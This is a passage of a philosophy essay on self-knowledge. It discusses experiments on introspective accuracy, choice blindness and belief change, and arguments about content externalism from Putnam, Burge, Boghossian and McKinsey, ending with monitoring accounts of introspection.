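Observers evidently learned a lot about the housing choices just by watching, and deciders may have learned some of what they knew in the same way. But deciders must also have had something that observers lacked. Morris and colleagues think it was probably introspection, but grant that it could have been private background knowledge. Ana may remember an earlier flat hunt, or have a theory that she is the kind of person who hates small homes. Two findings count against the background knowledge explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more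 accurate, and observers who resembled their decider demographically did no better than other observers. The second finding isn't very strong evidence, since other women of Ana's age and background may not share her theory about herself.

Ana also has evidence from the task itself that no observer could see. She may have thought "not another tiny kitchen", or felt a pang at giving up the bigger home. If she worked out her weights from such thoughts and feelings, Carruthers would say that she was interpreting herself, with better evidence than the observer had. So the gap counts against the view that people know how they choose only by watching what they do, but it does not show that their knowledge is direct. It also does not establish privileged access in the narrow sense. That would require an *equally informed* outsider to do worse, and the observers had all the public evidence but lacked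 the private evidence.

In one sense, an outsider also did better than the deciders. The researchers calculated the "true" weights from the choices alone, so by their own standard, anyone with the observers' evidence and a computer can know the weights perfectly. The comparison still suggests that the deciders had a way of knowing their weights that didn't depend on estimating them by eye from the choices.

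### Favourable conditions

Around half of the participants in the housing studies used a single attribute. This raised the average correlations, because someone who uses one attribute gets a correlation close to 1 just by naming it. Without these people, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films, where only 15% had used a single attribute. When the researchers counted only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the averages were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. So accuracy did not depend on people with very simple rules, or on people knowing which attributes they ignored, though it was clearly lower for films.

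Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, object that older studies with more than 100 choices probably tired people and pushed them towards simple rules they would not normally use. In their study, people make only 14 choices, each among three homes with six attributes, and then report how much weight they gave each attribute. A statistical technique from market research makes it possible to estimate an individual's weights from so few choices. People who did better on some of the study's measures were also happier with their choices. Others have since tried similar tasks on language models. In *Worth the Weight*, GPT-4o's reports matched its choices less well than people's reports matched theirs, while *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports that models could accurately describe weights that researchers had trained into them.

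Morris and colleagues' participants had other help too. They were told to attend to how they were choosing, which may have made them more accurate than usual, and the table listed everything that was supposed to matter. Most real choices don't come with such a list. The manager's table would have had rows for the candidate's experience and his answers about budgets, but none for his resemblance to someone she once dismissed. She could correctly report how much weight she gave each row and still miss the influence of that resemblance.

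The researchers also did not ask people to report the influence of position, the kind of influence that made the stocking experiment famous. They randomised which home appeared on which side and excluded anyone who picked the same side more than 80% of the time. A participant with a mild bias to the right could have earned an excellent score without noticing the bias.

People's accuracy also varied widely around the average, from near perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is probably noise, because a correlation over nine numbers is a rough measure of one person's accuracy. None of the traits the researchers tested, including attention, reasoning ability and experience with the type of choice, reliably predicted accuracy. People who described themselves on questionnaires as insightful were no more accurate than others.

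This last result gives some support to Argument C, according to which the feeling of knowing one's own mind is no evidence that one knows it directly. But the questionnaires asked people how reflective and insightful they are in general. Someone might judge that poorly and still be able to tell, when making a particular report, whether she was remembering or guessing.

### Looking in the wrong place

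The 2025 results conflict with those of 1977 less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson mostly studied influences that people had no reason to attend to, such as the position of a garment or a word pair they had learned for another task. Morris and colleagues studied influences that people had to read about in order to choose. On Ericsson and Simon's model, people can report what they attended to, so they should do well in Morris and colleagues' studies and badly in most of Nisbett and Wilson's. Some older research on weights also made people look less accurate than they were, because the researchers assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum and so compared many people's reports with a process those people had not used.

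In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) suggests that attention explains much more than this. The title refers to an experiment in which people absorbed in another task failed to notice a gorilla walking through the scene, though they could easily have seen it if they had been looking for it. Morris proposes that people miss many of their own mental processes for the same reason, and calls this "internal inattentional blindness".

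People often estimate how common murders are by trying to recall examples and judging how easily they come to mind. If Morris is right, someone who does this without realising it could notice it by attending to it. She still could not observe how her memory finds the examples, and Morris thinks processes such as early vision probably stay hidden however hard anyone tries. But by noticing that she relies on ease of recall, she would learn about as much as psychologists reported when they first described the process.

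Morris offers several reasons why people in the 1977 experiments didn't recognise the influences when an interviewer named them. Attending to one's own thinking is much harder than looking for a gorilla, because a step in a judgement may last a tenth of a second or less, and the person has to watch for it while also doing the task. When asked to introspect, people tend to offer theories and justifications instead, and some would rather not find out. Morris also leaves open the possibility that they were dimly aware of the influence at the time and then forgot it. Any of these would explain why asking people afterwards fails to produce the right answer, and why they might need training.

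So far there is little direct evidence for the hypothesis. Therapists and meditation teachers often say that their clients learn to notice thoughts they used to miss, but Morris points out that hardly anyone has checked this objectively. In experiments by Adam Hahn and colleagues, people who were asked to attend to their implicit attitudes (quick evaluative reactions that people often deny having) could then predict their scores on a test of these attitudes. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues found that people were less likely to miss a switch like the one in Johansson's photograph experiments if an interviewer had guided them through their experience of choosing. In both cases, though, people may only have become better at making inferences about themselves. The study of homes and films isn't direct evidence either, because everyone in it was told to pay attention, so there was no group to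 compare them with.

Morris describes an experiment that could provide better evidence. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but usually deny that familiarity has affected them. Researchers could train some people to attend to their own thinking and see whether they begin to report the influence. But trained people might just guess that familiarity matters. The researchers could test for this because the effect disappears when all the showings of an item come in a row, which hardly anyone would guess. People who reported an influence in the ordinary case but not in this one would probably be observing the influence rather than guessing. The researchers could also give observers the same training and see whether the participants improved more than the observers did.

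If such experiments succeed, premise A1 of Argument A should say only that the causes of people's beliefs are largely hidden from them when they pay attention in their usual way. The manager might have been able to notice the resemblance influencing her during the interview, even if she could no longer detect that influence when her colleague asked.

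## Mistakes about the belief itself

The manager may never find out that a resemblance shaped her view of the candidate, but nothing so far suggests that she is wrong about what her view is. Argument C requires cases in which people are wrong about what they believe. If people only ever invented reasons for their beliefs, someone who thinks we know our beliefs directly could reply that we can know what we believe without knowing why we believe it.

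Mistakes about what one believes are hard to establish because a change of mind can look the same. Suppose the manager says on Monday that the candidate would be weak. On Wednesday a colleague wrongly tells her that she had liked him a lot, and she agrees and says he would do well. She may still believe he would be weak, in which case she is wrong about what she now believes. She may have changed her mind and forgotten Monday's opinion, in which case she is wrong only about the past. Or she may never have made up her mind, and had no settled belief to report on either day.

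### Defending the opposite opinion

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, altered a questionnaire so that some of people's answers appeared to express the opposite opinion. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and the others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the law should forbid large-scale government surveillance of e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper that covered reversed versions of them. When people folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there. Someone who had agreed that the law should forbid surveillance then turned back to find her rating beside a statement that the law should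 permit it.

Participants read three of their answers aloud, two of which had been reversed. The experimenter confirmed each answer with them ("so you do agree that…?") and asked them to explain it. Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, usually saying that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers read the transcripts and agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own opinion at least once.

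These opinions were fairly strong. The average reversal that people missed moved their answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People were more likely to catch the reversal of an extreme answer, but they still missed almost a third of reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals than others.

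Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, argue that people who fail to notice such a switch may still know what they currently believe. ("Choice blindness" is the usual name for this failure.) Perhaps the woman who opposed surveillance and then defended it still opposes it, and is wrong when she says that she supports it. Or perhaps the form convinced her that she had supported it all along, and her opinion changed to match. In that case she is right about what she thinks now, but she hasn't noticed that she thought something different ten minutes ago. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett prefer this second reading for at least some of the experiments, partly because they think we should believe people who sincerely report and defend a view unless we have a good reason not to.

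Hall and colleagues also consider whether such people had a real attitude at all. They are reluctant to say that they didn't, since this would imply that about half of Swedes have no articulated attitudes on the most prominent moral issues of the day. But a milder version of this may still be true. Someone can know several good points on each side of the surveillance debate, and lean towards whichever side she has just been thinking about, without having settled on either.

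### How long the new opinions last

What people say once they can no longer see the false answer should help distinguish these readings. If the woman opposed surveillance throughout, she should say so when she next gets the chance. If she changed her mind, the new opinion should last for a while.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). In their first experiment, 140 people at a Swedish university used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements from 0 to 100. The tablet then moved two of their answers across the midpoint and showed them these along with two unaltered ones. Half of the participants only had to read out each answer and say what it meant, while the rest also had to explain why they had given it. Everyone could change an answer by pressing a button. They rated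 the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later, before the researchers told them about the trick. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people. In both experiments, people accepted about half of the altered answers.

The table gives the share of later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original answer. Figures before the slash are from the first experiment, and those after it are from the second.

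| What happened to the original answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tablet altered it and the person accepted this | 73% / 67% | 41% / 47% |
| The tablet altered it and the person corrected it | 10% / 6% | 10% / 8% |
| The tablet left it alone | 11% / 13% | 12% / 17% |

The contrast between the first row and the others exaggerates the effect. People mostly accepted changes to answers they had felt less sure of, and those opinions might have changed anyway. Comparing all the altered answers, accepted or not, with all the unaltered ones is fairer, because the tablet selected at random which to alter. By this measure, altering an answer moved the person's opinion by 12 or 13 points after a few minutes, but after a week by only about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. Among people who accepted a change, those who had explained the false answer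 moved about 10 points further than those who had only read it out. Talking for longer made no detectable difference.

These results suggest that people had not simply kept their original opinion and misreported it, since many still gave the new opinion on a fresh questionnaire with no false answer in front of them. But after a week, more than half of the accepted answers were back on the original side, so the old opinion had not simply disappeared either. We would expect roughly this pattern from people who had never quite settled the matter.

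A rating is also only one sign of a belief. If a standing belief is a set of dispositions, a real change of mind should affect other attitudes too, but the evidence for such effects is mixed. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to a survey before a Swedish election. Respondents detected no more than 22% of the changes, and some shifted their voting intentions. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues tried the same before an Argentine presidential election. In the street, 56 people missed 60% of the altered answers they discussed, but none of those who favoured a candidate switched to the other. Among the 3,106 people who finished an online version, 5% of those who saw altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of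 those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people rarely noticed when researchers made their ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump look more open-minded, and many defended the new ratings. But their later judgements of each candidate's competence did not differ from a control group's.

### Whether people really miss the switch

The effect is not confined to political attitudes. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that a substantial portion of people endorsed and justified reversals of their answers about religion, including whether there is life after death. Religious people were as likely as atheists to notice the reversals. But someone who accepts a false answer may not have been fooled by it.

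Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the switch and keep quiet. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between two photographs in each of 30 rounds. In eight rounds, the computer then showed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They objected to 56% of these switches. After the researchers explained what had happened, they correctly picked out 84% of the switched pairs and wrongly picked very few others. The ten people who had never objected picked out the switched pairs as well as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them, which is not confabulation if they did it knowingly.

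The memory test alone is weak evidence that people noticed the switches at the time, because someone who remembers which photograph she chose and which one she had to explain can work out later that they differed. Pupil measurements are stronger evidence, because pupils widen with surprise and the researchers found that they widened at unreported switches too.

It is less clear how much of this applies to opinions. Eight switches in 30 rounds are easier to spot than two sentences reversed by sleight of hand in one's own questionnaire. Hall and colleagues gave people several chances at the end to voice suspicions, and counted a reversal as detected if the person then said it had felt wrong and could point it out. Someone who was only being polite would also have little reason to repeat the new opinion a week later. Keeping quiet probably explains some of the accepted reversals, but I would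 be surprised if it explained most of them.

Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people report more mismatches when the experimenter seems less reliable. So whether people accept a false answer as their own depends partly on whether they trust the record over their memory. Trusting the record is often sensible, because a form that someone filled in ten minutes ago is normally excellent evidence of what she answered.

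Some people also seem to retain a trace of their original answer without noticing the switch. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI-written texts and noticed only 9% of the swaps, but some of those who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted the text they had really chosen. In the online Argentine study, people who accepted an altered answer rated their confidence in it at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for genuine answers of similar strength. Rieznik and colleagues infer that people unconsciously monitor their own explanations. But the altered answers were always near the middle of the scale, so people with strong opinions may instead have felt unsure of them because they looked too mild.

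### Misremembering what one used to think

In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) changed people's minds without trickery. At the start of a semester, American students rated how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers invited back only those with a fairly definite view. About two months later, these students read a long article that used research to argue for one side. They then rated their current belief and tried to reproduce their original rating.

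On a scale recoded so that 1 is complete confidence in the student's original side and 9 is complete confidence in the other, students who read an opposing article moved from 2.2 to 4.0 on average, but recalled having started at 3.6. The belief they recalled was therefore about three-quarters of the way from their old belief to their new one. A second experiment gave almost the same result. Students who had understood or remembered the article better were no better at recalling their earlier belief.

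The students were wrong about a past belief, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they were wrong about their present one. Wolfe and Williams think that people may assume their beliefs are stable and work out the old belief from the current one. A student who does this is inferring what she used to believe, which she can't learn by introspection.

She may not have had much of a past belief to remember, either. Wolfe and Williams point out that some students may have first formed an opinion while filling in the questionnaire. Few of them probably had children, and the researchers chose the topic partly because they expected students to be relatively uncommitted on it.

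### Predicting one's own implicit attitudes

All these experiments rely on what people say, but others compare that with how people react when they have no time to think. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort faces and words as fast as they can using two keys. If someone is slower when black faces share a key with pleasant words than when white faces do, the test scores them as preferring white people. These scores often match people's stated attitudes poorly, and many psychologists took this to mean that people are unaware of the attitudes behind their scores.

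A 2014 study by Adam Hahn and colleagues counts against this. People predicted their Implicit Association Test scores for five social groups surprisingly well, although their stated attitudes matched the scores poorly. Apparently they were aware of their quick reactions but, when asked for their attitudes, reported what they thought on reflection.

But people might have guessed their scores from what they know about others of their age, race or politics. Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi tested this in 2023, in eight studies with about 8,000 people and a much wider range of topics. People predicted their own scores far better than observers who knew only their demographic details. Accuracy varied widely between people and topics, though, and predictions followed people's stated attitudes more closely than their actual scores, so some of the accuracy came from inference. The observers also had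 far less information than those who watched 100 choices between homes, so the comparison does not establish privileged access in the narrow sense.

These studies weaken one popular example of people not knowing their own current mental state. They are less relevant to belief, because a quick reaction for or against something is not itself a belief about it. Someone who flinches at every dog may still know that her neighbour's spaniel is harmless.

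### Juliet

Reactions are harder to set aside when they affect most of what a person does. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a white professor, Juliet, who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and concluded that the races are equally intelligent. She argues for this sincerely and well. Yet when she looks around a new class, the black students never seem bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more if it comes from a black student, and black applicants for an office job have to do more to convince her that they are capable. Schwitzgebel allows that Juliet may know this about herself and try to correct for it.

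To say that Juliet is wrong about what she believes is to ignore much of her conduct. We usually judge what other people believe by what they expect and what surprises them, and by this standard she believes that black people are less intelligent. Her statement that she believes in equality would then be a false report of a present belief, which is what Argument C requires. But her belief in equality guides how she argues, what she teaches and how she corrects her own first impressions, and these are dispositions too.

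Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet is in between believing in equality and not believing in it, so neither description is quite right. On his account, to believe something is to fit a certain profile of dispositions, and people can fit it partly, just as someone may be outgoing with friends and shy at work. When Juliet says she believes in equality, she overstates how uniform her dispositions are. A critic might fairly complain that this redescribes the conflict without explaining it, but that is no reason to think there must be a hidden fact about whether she really believes in equality.

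Others would say that Juliet does believe in equality but also has another mental state that conflicts with this belief. Tamar Gendler calls such states "aliefs". Her example is someone who steps onto a glass walkway above a canyon, fully believes that it will hold, and trembles anyway. If Juliet is like this, her report of her belief is true, and at most she might fail to notice the alief. The comparison works well for a flash of surprise but less well for her impressions of who is bright and whom to hire, because those impressions are themselves assessments of people's intelligence, while trembling is not an assessment of the glass.

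If Juliet's reactions are as pervasive as Schwitzgebel stipulates, the in-between verdict seems the most accurate. If they amount to a moment's surprise that she discounts, it is simpler to say that she believes in equality. The same goes for the manager if she judges the candidate as good as anyone but still treats him as a risk. On any of the three verdicts, both women can be right about what they consciously judge, but they are mistaken if they assume that the judgement determines how they are disposed to act.

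### False reports and Argument C

To apply Argument C to beliefs, a sceptic needs people who sincerely misreport a present belief and notice nothing odd. Thousands of people in the choice-blindness surveys seem to fit this description, but if the false answers changed their opinions, they reported their present opinions correctly. In that case, they were mistaken about their earlier answers, because they trusted a doctored record.

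Carruthers could still use the result to argue that people don't have direct access to their opinions. If the woman who opposed surveillance could detect her opinion directly, she should have noticed that it clashed with the statement in front of her. Participants often noticed no such clash, which suggests that they inferred their opinions from the form, much as Daryl Bem's self-perception theory would predict. But the form may have changed the woman's opinion without being her evidence that she held it. She may have seen that she had apparently supported surveillance, thought of good reasons for it, and come to support it. She could then know her new opinion in whatever way people ordinarily know their opinions, including directly.

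The surveys bear more closely on premise C2, that an invented report seems to the person just like a real one. The two seem alike at least to a listener. In the 2012 survey, raters could tell from people's explanations roughly how strongly those people had rated a statement, and did so no worse for reversed answers than for genuine ones. The people giving the explanations may have had slightly more evidence of a difference, if the lower confidence found in Argentina was a response to the switch. But that difference was six points in 100, averaged over thousands of answers, which is too small for anyone to tell from it that a particular answer is not her own.

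## Knowing a belief whose content is fixed by things one does not know

The manager would have believed the same thing about the candidate if she had based her belief on his answers instead of a resemblance. Because the content of her belief is distinct from its causes, it is easy to reject Argument A's premise that a person can't know a belief without knowing what formed it. But many philosophers think that facts a person knows nothing about can also determine *what* she believes. On this view, called content externalism, the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings.

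### Twin Earth

The best-known argument for externalism comes from Hilary Putnam. He imagines a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes just like H2O. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact double on Twin Earth (ignoring the water in their bodies), and neither knows any chemistry. When Oscar says "water is wet", he is talking about H2O, while his double uses the same words to talk about XYZ, or "twater".

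The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) explains that the next step relies on Gottlob Frege's view that a word's meaning determines what it refers to. If the two men refer to different liquids, they must mean different things by "water". Since they are the same inside, the meaning must depend partly on something outside them. Externalists extend this to the thoughts that the words express, and hold that Oscar believes that water is wet while his double believes that twater is wet.

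Tyler Burge argued that the content of a person's beliefs also depends on how other people use words. Someone has the concept of arthritis partly because her community uses the word "arthritis" in a certain way. In a community that used it for all rheumatoid ailments, her double would have a different concept. In a real example, British and American English swap the words "chicory" and "endive". A Briton and an American who can't tell the plants apart might both say "I like chicory", with the same leaves in mind, but have beliefs about different plants.

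Some philosophers reject externalism, and others hold that thoughts also have a "narrow" content that does not depend on surroundings. But if externalism is even partly right, it seems to support a new argument for doubt:

1. Oscar's surroundings partly fix what he is thinking, in ways he knows nothing about.
2. A person can't know what he is thinking without knowing what fixes it.
3. So Oscar doesn't know what he is thinking.

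This is Argument A with "what fixes it" in place of "what formed it". The second premise is more tempting here, because a belief could have had a different cause and still been the same belief, whereas Oscar's thought would not be about water if different facts had fixed its content. But the premise relies on the principle that people can know a thing has a property only if they know the facts that make it so, and that principle is false in general. In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian (1989) gives the example of a coin that is round because of how the molecules at its edge are arranged. Anyone can see that the coin is round without knowing about the molecules. If people don't need to know what makes a thing have a property, it is hard to see why they would need to know what merely caused it.

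### Burge's reply

The coin example does not explain how Oscar knows what he is thinking, but Burge offered an explanation in 1988. Suppose Oscar judges, "I am thinking that water is wet."

1. To make this judgement he has to think that water is wet, because the judgement contains that thought.
2. His surroundings make the contained thought a thought about water.
3. He does not have this thought and then describe it in a separate one, which might get the liquid wrong. He uses the concept of water once, so whatever makes the contained thought about water also makes the whole judgement say that he is thinking about water.
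4. In the same way, his double thinks about twater and judges that he is thinking about twater.
5. So both men are right, and neither needs any chemistry to be right.

Burge called such judgements self-verifying, because making one is enough to make it true. But being bound to be right is not obviously the same as knowing. In a reply quoted in *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004), a course handout, he called it a "fundamental mistake" to suppose that people must know the conditions that make perceptual knowledge possible before they can have any. Oscar can see that there is a glass on the table without knowing any optics. Likewise, he can be justified in his judgement about his own thought without background information, because he only needs to think the thought in this self-referring way.

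"Thinking" here means having something in mind. Oscar can't be wrong that he now has in mind the thought that water is wet, but he could be doubting it or considering it for the sake of argument.

Burge's account works less well for standing beliefs, because judging "I believe that water is wet" does not make Oscar believe it. The manager can say "I believe he is as good as anyone" and so have the thought that he is, without holding the belief. Boghossian points out that the same is true of fears and desires. It is even true of a thought that has just passed, since someone can judge "I just thought that water is wet" without having thought it. He regards knowing what one has just thought as a central case of self-knowledge, and Burge's account does not explain it.

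Part of the account still carries over. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* notes that the conditions required for someone to think a content are also met when she ascribes an attitude with that content to herself. So when Oscar says that he believes water is wet, he does not mistakenly ascribe to himself a belief about twater. He may be wrong that he believes it, but that could happen even if externalism were false.

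In 1996 Burge gave a different account of how people know their other attitudes. To reason critically, a person has to consider whether her reasons support her beliefs, and she can't do this unless she can rely on her judgements about what those beliefs are. Burge argued that this role in critical reasoning is part of what entitles her to rely on those judgements. But even if critical reasoning requires people to know their beliefs, that doesn't explain how they know them.

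### Slow switching

Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep and he never finds out. At first his word "water" still refers to H2O. But after he has spent long enough drinking XYZ and talking to the locals about it, the word refers to XYZ, and his thoughts have changed too, without his noticing.

Boghossian uses this case to argue that Oscar does not know what he is thinking. Normally, you can know that the coin in your hand is a dime without ruling out every imaginable counterfeit. But if many counterfeits are around, you have to be able to rule them out, even if you have never heard of them. Similarly, most people can ignore Twin Earth, but someone who has been shuttled between the planets has to be able to rule out that he is thinking about the other liquid, because he easily could have been, and he can't do this without investigating his surroundings.

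Ted Warfield replies that this shows only that people would not know their thoughts if someone were switching them, and that nobody is doing so. Peter Ludlow answers that less dramatic switches happen all the time. An American who settles in Britain may come to mean something different by "chicory" without realising it, and "pragmatism" stands for different doctrines in different philosophical circles.

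Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens have a better reply, which distinguishes thoughts from counterfeit coins. If your dime were a fake, you would still believe it was a dime, and you would be wrong. But if Oscar were thinking about twater, he would not believe that he was thinking about water, because his judgement about his thought would be about twater too. Falvey and Owens grant that he lacks "comparative" knowledge, that is, he can't tell by reflection that he is thinking about water *rather than* twater. But he probably doesn't need it to know what he is thinking, since a man can know that he is thinking about his neighbour even if he couldn't tell her from her identical twin.

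### The argument from memory

Burge conceded that if Oscar learned about the switches, he might not know whether he had been thinking about water or twater the day before. Boghossian found this puzzling, because it implies that Oscar knows today what he is thinking today but won't know it tomorrow. He argued roughly as follows:

1. If Oscar forgets nothing, then whatever he knew before the switch he still knows after it.
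2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. After the switch, he does not know what he was thinking before it.
4. So he did not know it at the time either.

Philosophers have challenged all three premises. Anthony Brueckner objects to the first, arguing that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver may know that there is a barn nearby and then stop knowing it when she enters a county full of fake barns. Oscar might lose knowledge in the same way when he is switched.

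Ludlow proposed instead that what a person remembers depends on where he is when he recalls it, so that on Twin Earth Oscar's old thoughts about water come back as thoughts about twater. This would be useful in some ways. If Oscar learned on Earth that people can drown in water, he will now believe that they can drown in twater, which is also true. But it would turn some true memories into false ones. If Oscar remembers loving the taste of water as a child, he will now credit his younger self with a thought about twater, which he never had. Brueckner thinks losing a memory's content in this way is forgetting, in which case the second premise is false.

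Burge rejects the third premise. He holds that one job of memory is to keep a thought available with its content unchanged. Long chains of reasoning depend on this, since the conclusion is worthless if the earlier steps have changed meaning by the time the person reaches it. If Oscar's memory does this, he still knows what he thought before the switch, although he can't say which of the two liquids it was about. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, complains that both sides have overlooked the science of memory.

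The third premise is the weakest part of Boghossian's argument, because it is easy to confuse knowing what one thought with being able to tell that thought apart from another. Wolfe and Williams's students misremembered how strongly they had believed something, whereas Oscar may remember his old opinion perfectly and only be unable to distinguish it from one he would have expressed in the same words.

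### Knowing too much

Michael McKinsey argues that if externalism is true and people also know their thoughts in a special way, they can know things that nobody could know just by thinking. He first published the argument in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access* (1991). As McKinsey (2003), in *Transmission of Warrant and Closure of Apriority*, restates it, it runs:

1. Oscar can know a priori that he is thinking that water is wet. (Here "a priori" means just by thinking, without observation, investigation or empirical assumptions.)
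2. His thinking this logically implies some fact about the outside world, such as that water exists.
3. So he can deduce that fact, and know a priori that water exists.

The conclusion is absurd, so McKinsey infers that the premises can't both be true. His argument concerns the special method of self-knowledge that Byrne calls "peculiar" access, not the greater security of that knowledge. Oscar could still be the best judge of what he is thinking even if he did not know it a priori.

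The second premise is the obvious one to resist. Twin Earth suggests that contact with water is enough to give someone thoughts about water, but not that it is necessary. Burge imagined a person who lives alone on a planet without water and arrives at the concept of water by hypothesising the H2O molecule. If this is possible, Oscar can't deduce that water exists just from the fact that he is thinking about it. Perhaps his own thoughts about water do depend on there being water, but he would have to discover this by investigation, just as chemists had to discover that water is H2O. So the ignorance that seemed to threaten his self-knowledge also keeps him from making the absurd deduction.

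McKinsey (1994), in *The Consequences of Anti-Individualism*, responds that externalism is trivial unless the dependence is conceptual, so that Oscar could discover it by thinking. Everyone agrees that his thoughts depend on some outside facts, such as his having been born. But he had to be born to have any thoughts at all, whereas externalists claim that what he is thinking about depends on which liquid he has been drinking. That claim is not trivial, even if he can't discover the dependence by thinking.

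McKinsey accepts externalism and gives up the claim that people can know all their thoughts a priori. If Laura sees George walk by and thinks that he is cute, she can't know a priori that she is thinking this about George, because her having this thought implies that George exists. This seems right, but it does little harm to her self-knowledge. She needed to see George to have the thought, but she does not have to work out what she is thinking from what she saw.

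### Boghossian's trilemma

Boghossian thinks externalism only drew attention to an older problem, the trilemma mentioned under Argument B. The trilemma is that people must know their thoughts by inference, by inner observation or on the basis of nothing.

Boghossian's main target here is Ryle's view that people learn about their own minds by watching their behaviour. If you think, "Even lousy composers sometimes write great arias," you know at once that you thought it, before the thought could affect your behaviour. Carruthers could reply that your evidence is the sentence you heard in your head. Boghossian also gives a more general argument. He assumes that a person can justify one belief by another only if she knows that she has the other. If the manager infers that she believes the candidate is weak, she must already know that she has some other belief from which she infers it. If she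 inferred that one too, she must have known of a third, and so on for ever. If that demanding assumption about justification is right, not *all* self-knowledge can be inferential. But the manager could still infer her standing beliefs from feelings and inner speech that she knows directly.

Boghossian argues that we can't know our thoughts by inner observation, because inspecting a thing can reveal only its intrinsic properties, those it has regardless of how it is related to anything else. A coin's value is not intrinsic, and people can recognize it at a glance only because the design indicates it. If all coins looked alike, and their value depended on which mint had made them, nobody could tell a coin's value by looking at it. In his view, thoughts are like these unmarked coins. This is a problem even for philosophers who think that content depends only on what is in the head, because they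 usually hold that a thought's causal role (what tends to produce it and what it tends to lead to) makes it about water and not about gin. A person can't observe that role by inspecting a single thought. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* likewise argues that such theories make self-knowledge at least as hard to explain as externalism does.

Boghossian admits that the comparison would fail if people thought in a mental language whose symbols had recognisable shapes. Some philosophers believe that people do, but he considers this too large an assumption to make without argument. He adds that we read a coin's value from its design by a quick inference, which is not how we know our own thoughts.

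The remaining option is that people know their thoughts on the basis of nothing, or at least nothing empirical. Some judgements are like this. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone thinks it, and nobody needs evidence for it. Burge's self-verifying judgements are similar. But Boghossian would expect such knowledge to have no gaps or mistakes, and people do make mistakes about their own minds. The best explanation he can find is that they were badly placed to get the relevant evidence, which implies that when they are right, it is because they had that evidence. He notes the irony that self-knowledge would be easier to explain if Descartes had been right that it never fails.

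However, knowledge without empirical evidence may not have to be perfect. The handout on Burge raises the question of where ordinary a priori knowledge fits among the three options. People do not learn by observation that a simple step in a proof is valid, but some are better than others at seeing that it is, and people do worse when tired or distracted. Self-knowledge might be imperfect for similar reasons.

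Boghossian called the problem a paradox, but he did not conclude that people do not know their own minds. He was confident that one of the options would turn out to work, though he could not say which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge, some philosophers have since replied that a person can recognise a thought without identifying the relations that make it the thought it is. Others have replied that inferred self-knowledge can still be privileged. Still others hold that people do observe their attitudes, and these philosophers take this as a reason to doubt that attitudes are relational at all.

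## Accounts on which self-knowledge is direct

According to Argument B, the manager can only infer that she believes the candidate is weak, because the belief is not conscious. Philosophers who think she knows it directly disagree about where this argument goes wrong. They also need to answer Boghossian's trilemma.

### A monitor for beliefs

John Locke thought that people's source of ideas about their own minds was so like sight or hearing that "internal Sense" was a fair name for it. Modern versions of this view are claims about machinery. David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process", and Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich suggested how a simple scanner might work in *Mindreading* (2003), in a passage that a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) quotes. They picture the mind as keeping its beliefs in a "Belief Box". (The box is a figure of speech. A representation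 is "in" it if it does the work of a belief.) If the manager's belief is in the box, a monitoring mechanism takes three steps:

1. It copies the representation "the candidate would be weak".
2. It puts the copy into the frame "I believe that ___".
3. It places the result back in the box.

The manager now believes that she believes he would be weak. Nichols and Stich say that such a mechanism would be trivial to implement.

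A monitor like this could be very reliable even if its owner had no idea where her beliefs came from. It copies the finished belief, so it works equally well whatever produced that belief. It also doesn't have to work out what the belief is about, because whatever makes Oscar's belief about water also makes the copy about water, much as in Burge's account of self-verifying judgements. And if the box contains no record of how a belief got there, the manager will have to guess when her colleague asks why she holds it, as many of Nisbett and Wilson's participants seem to have done. So if people have such a monitor, premise A2 of Argument A is false.

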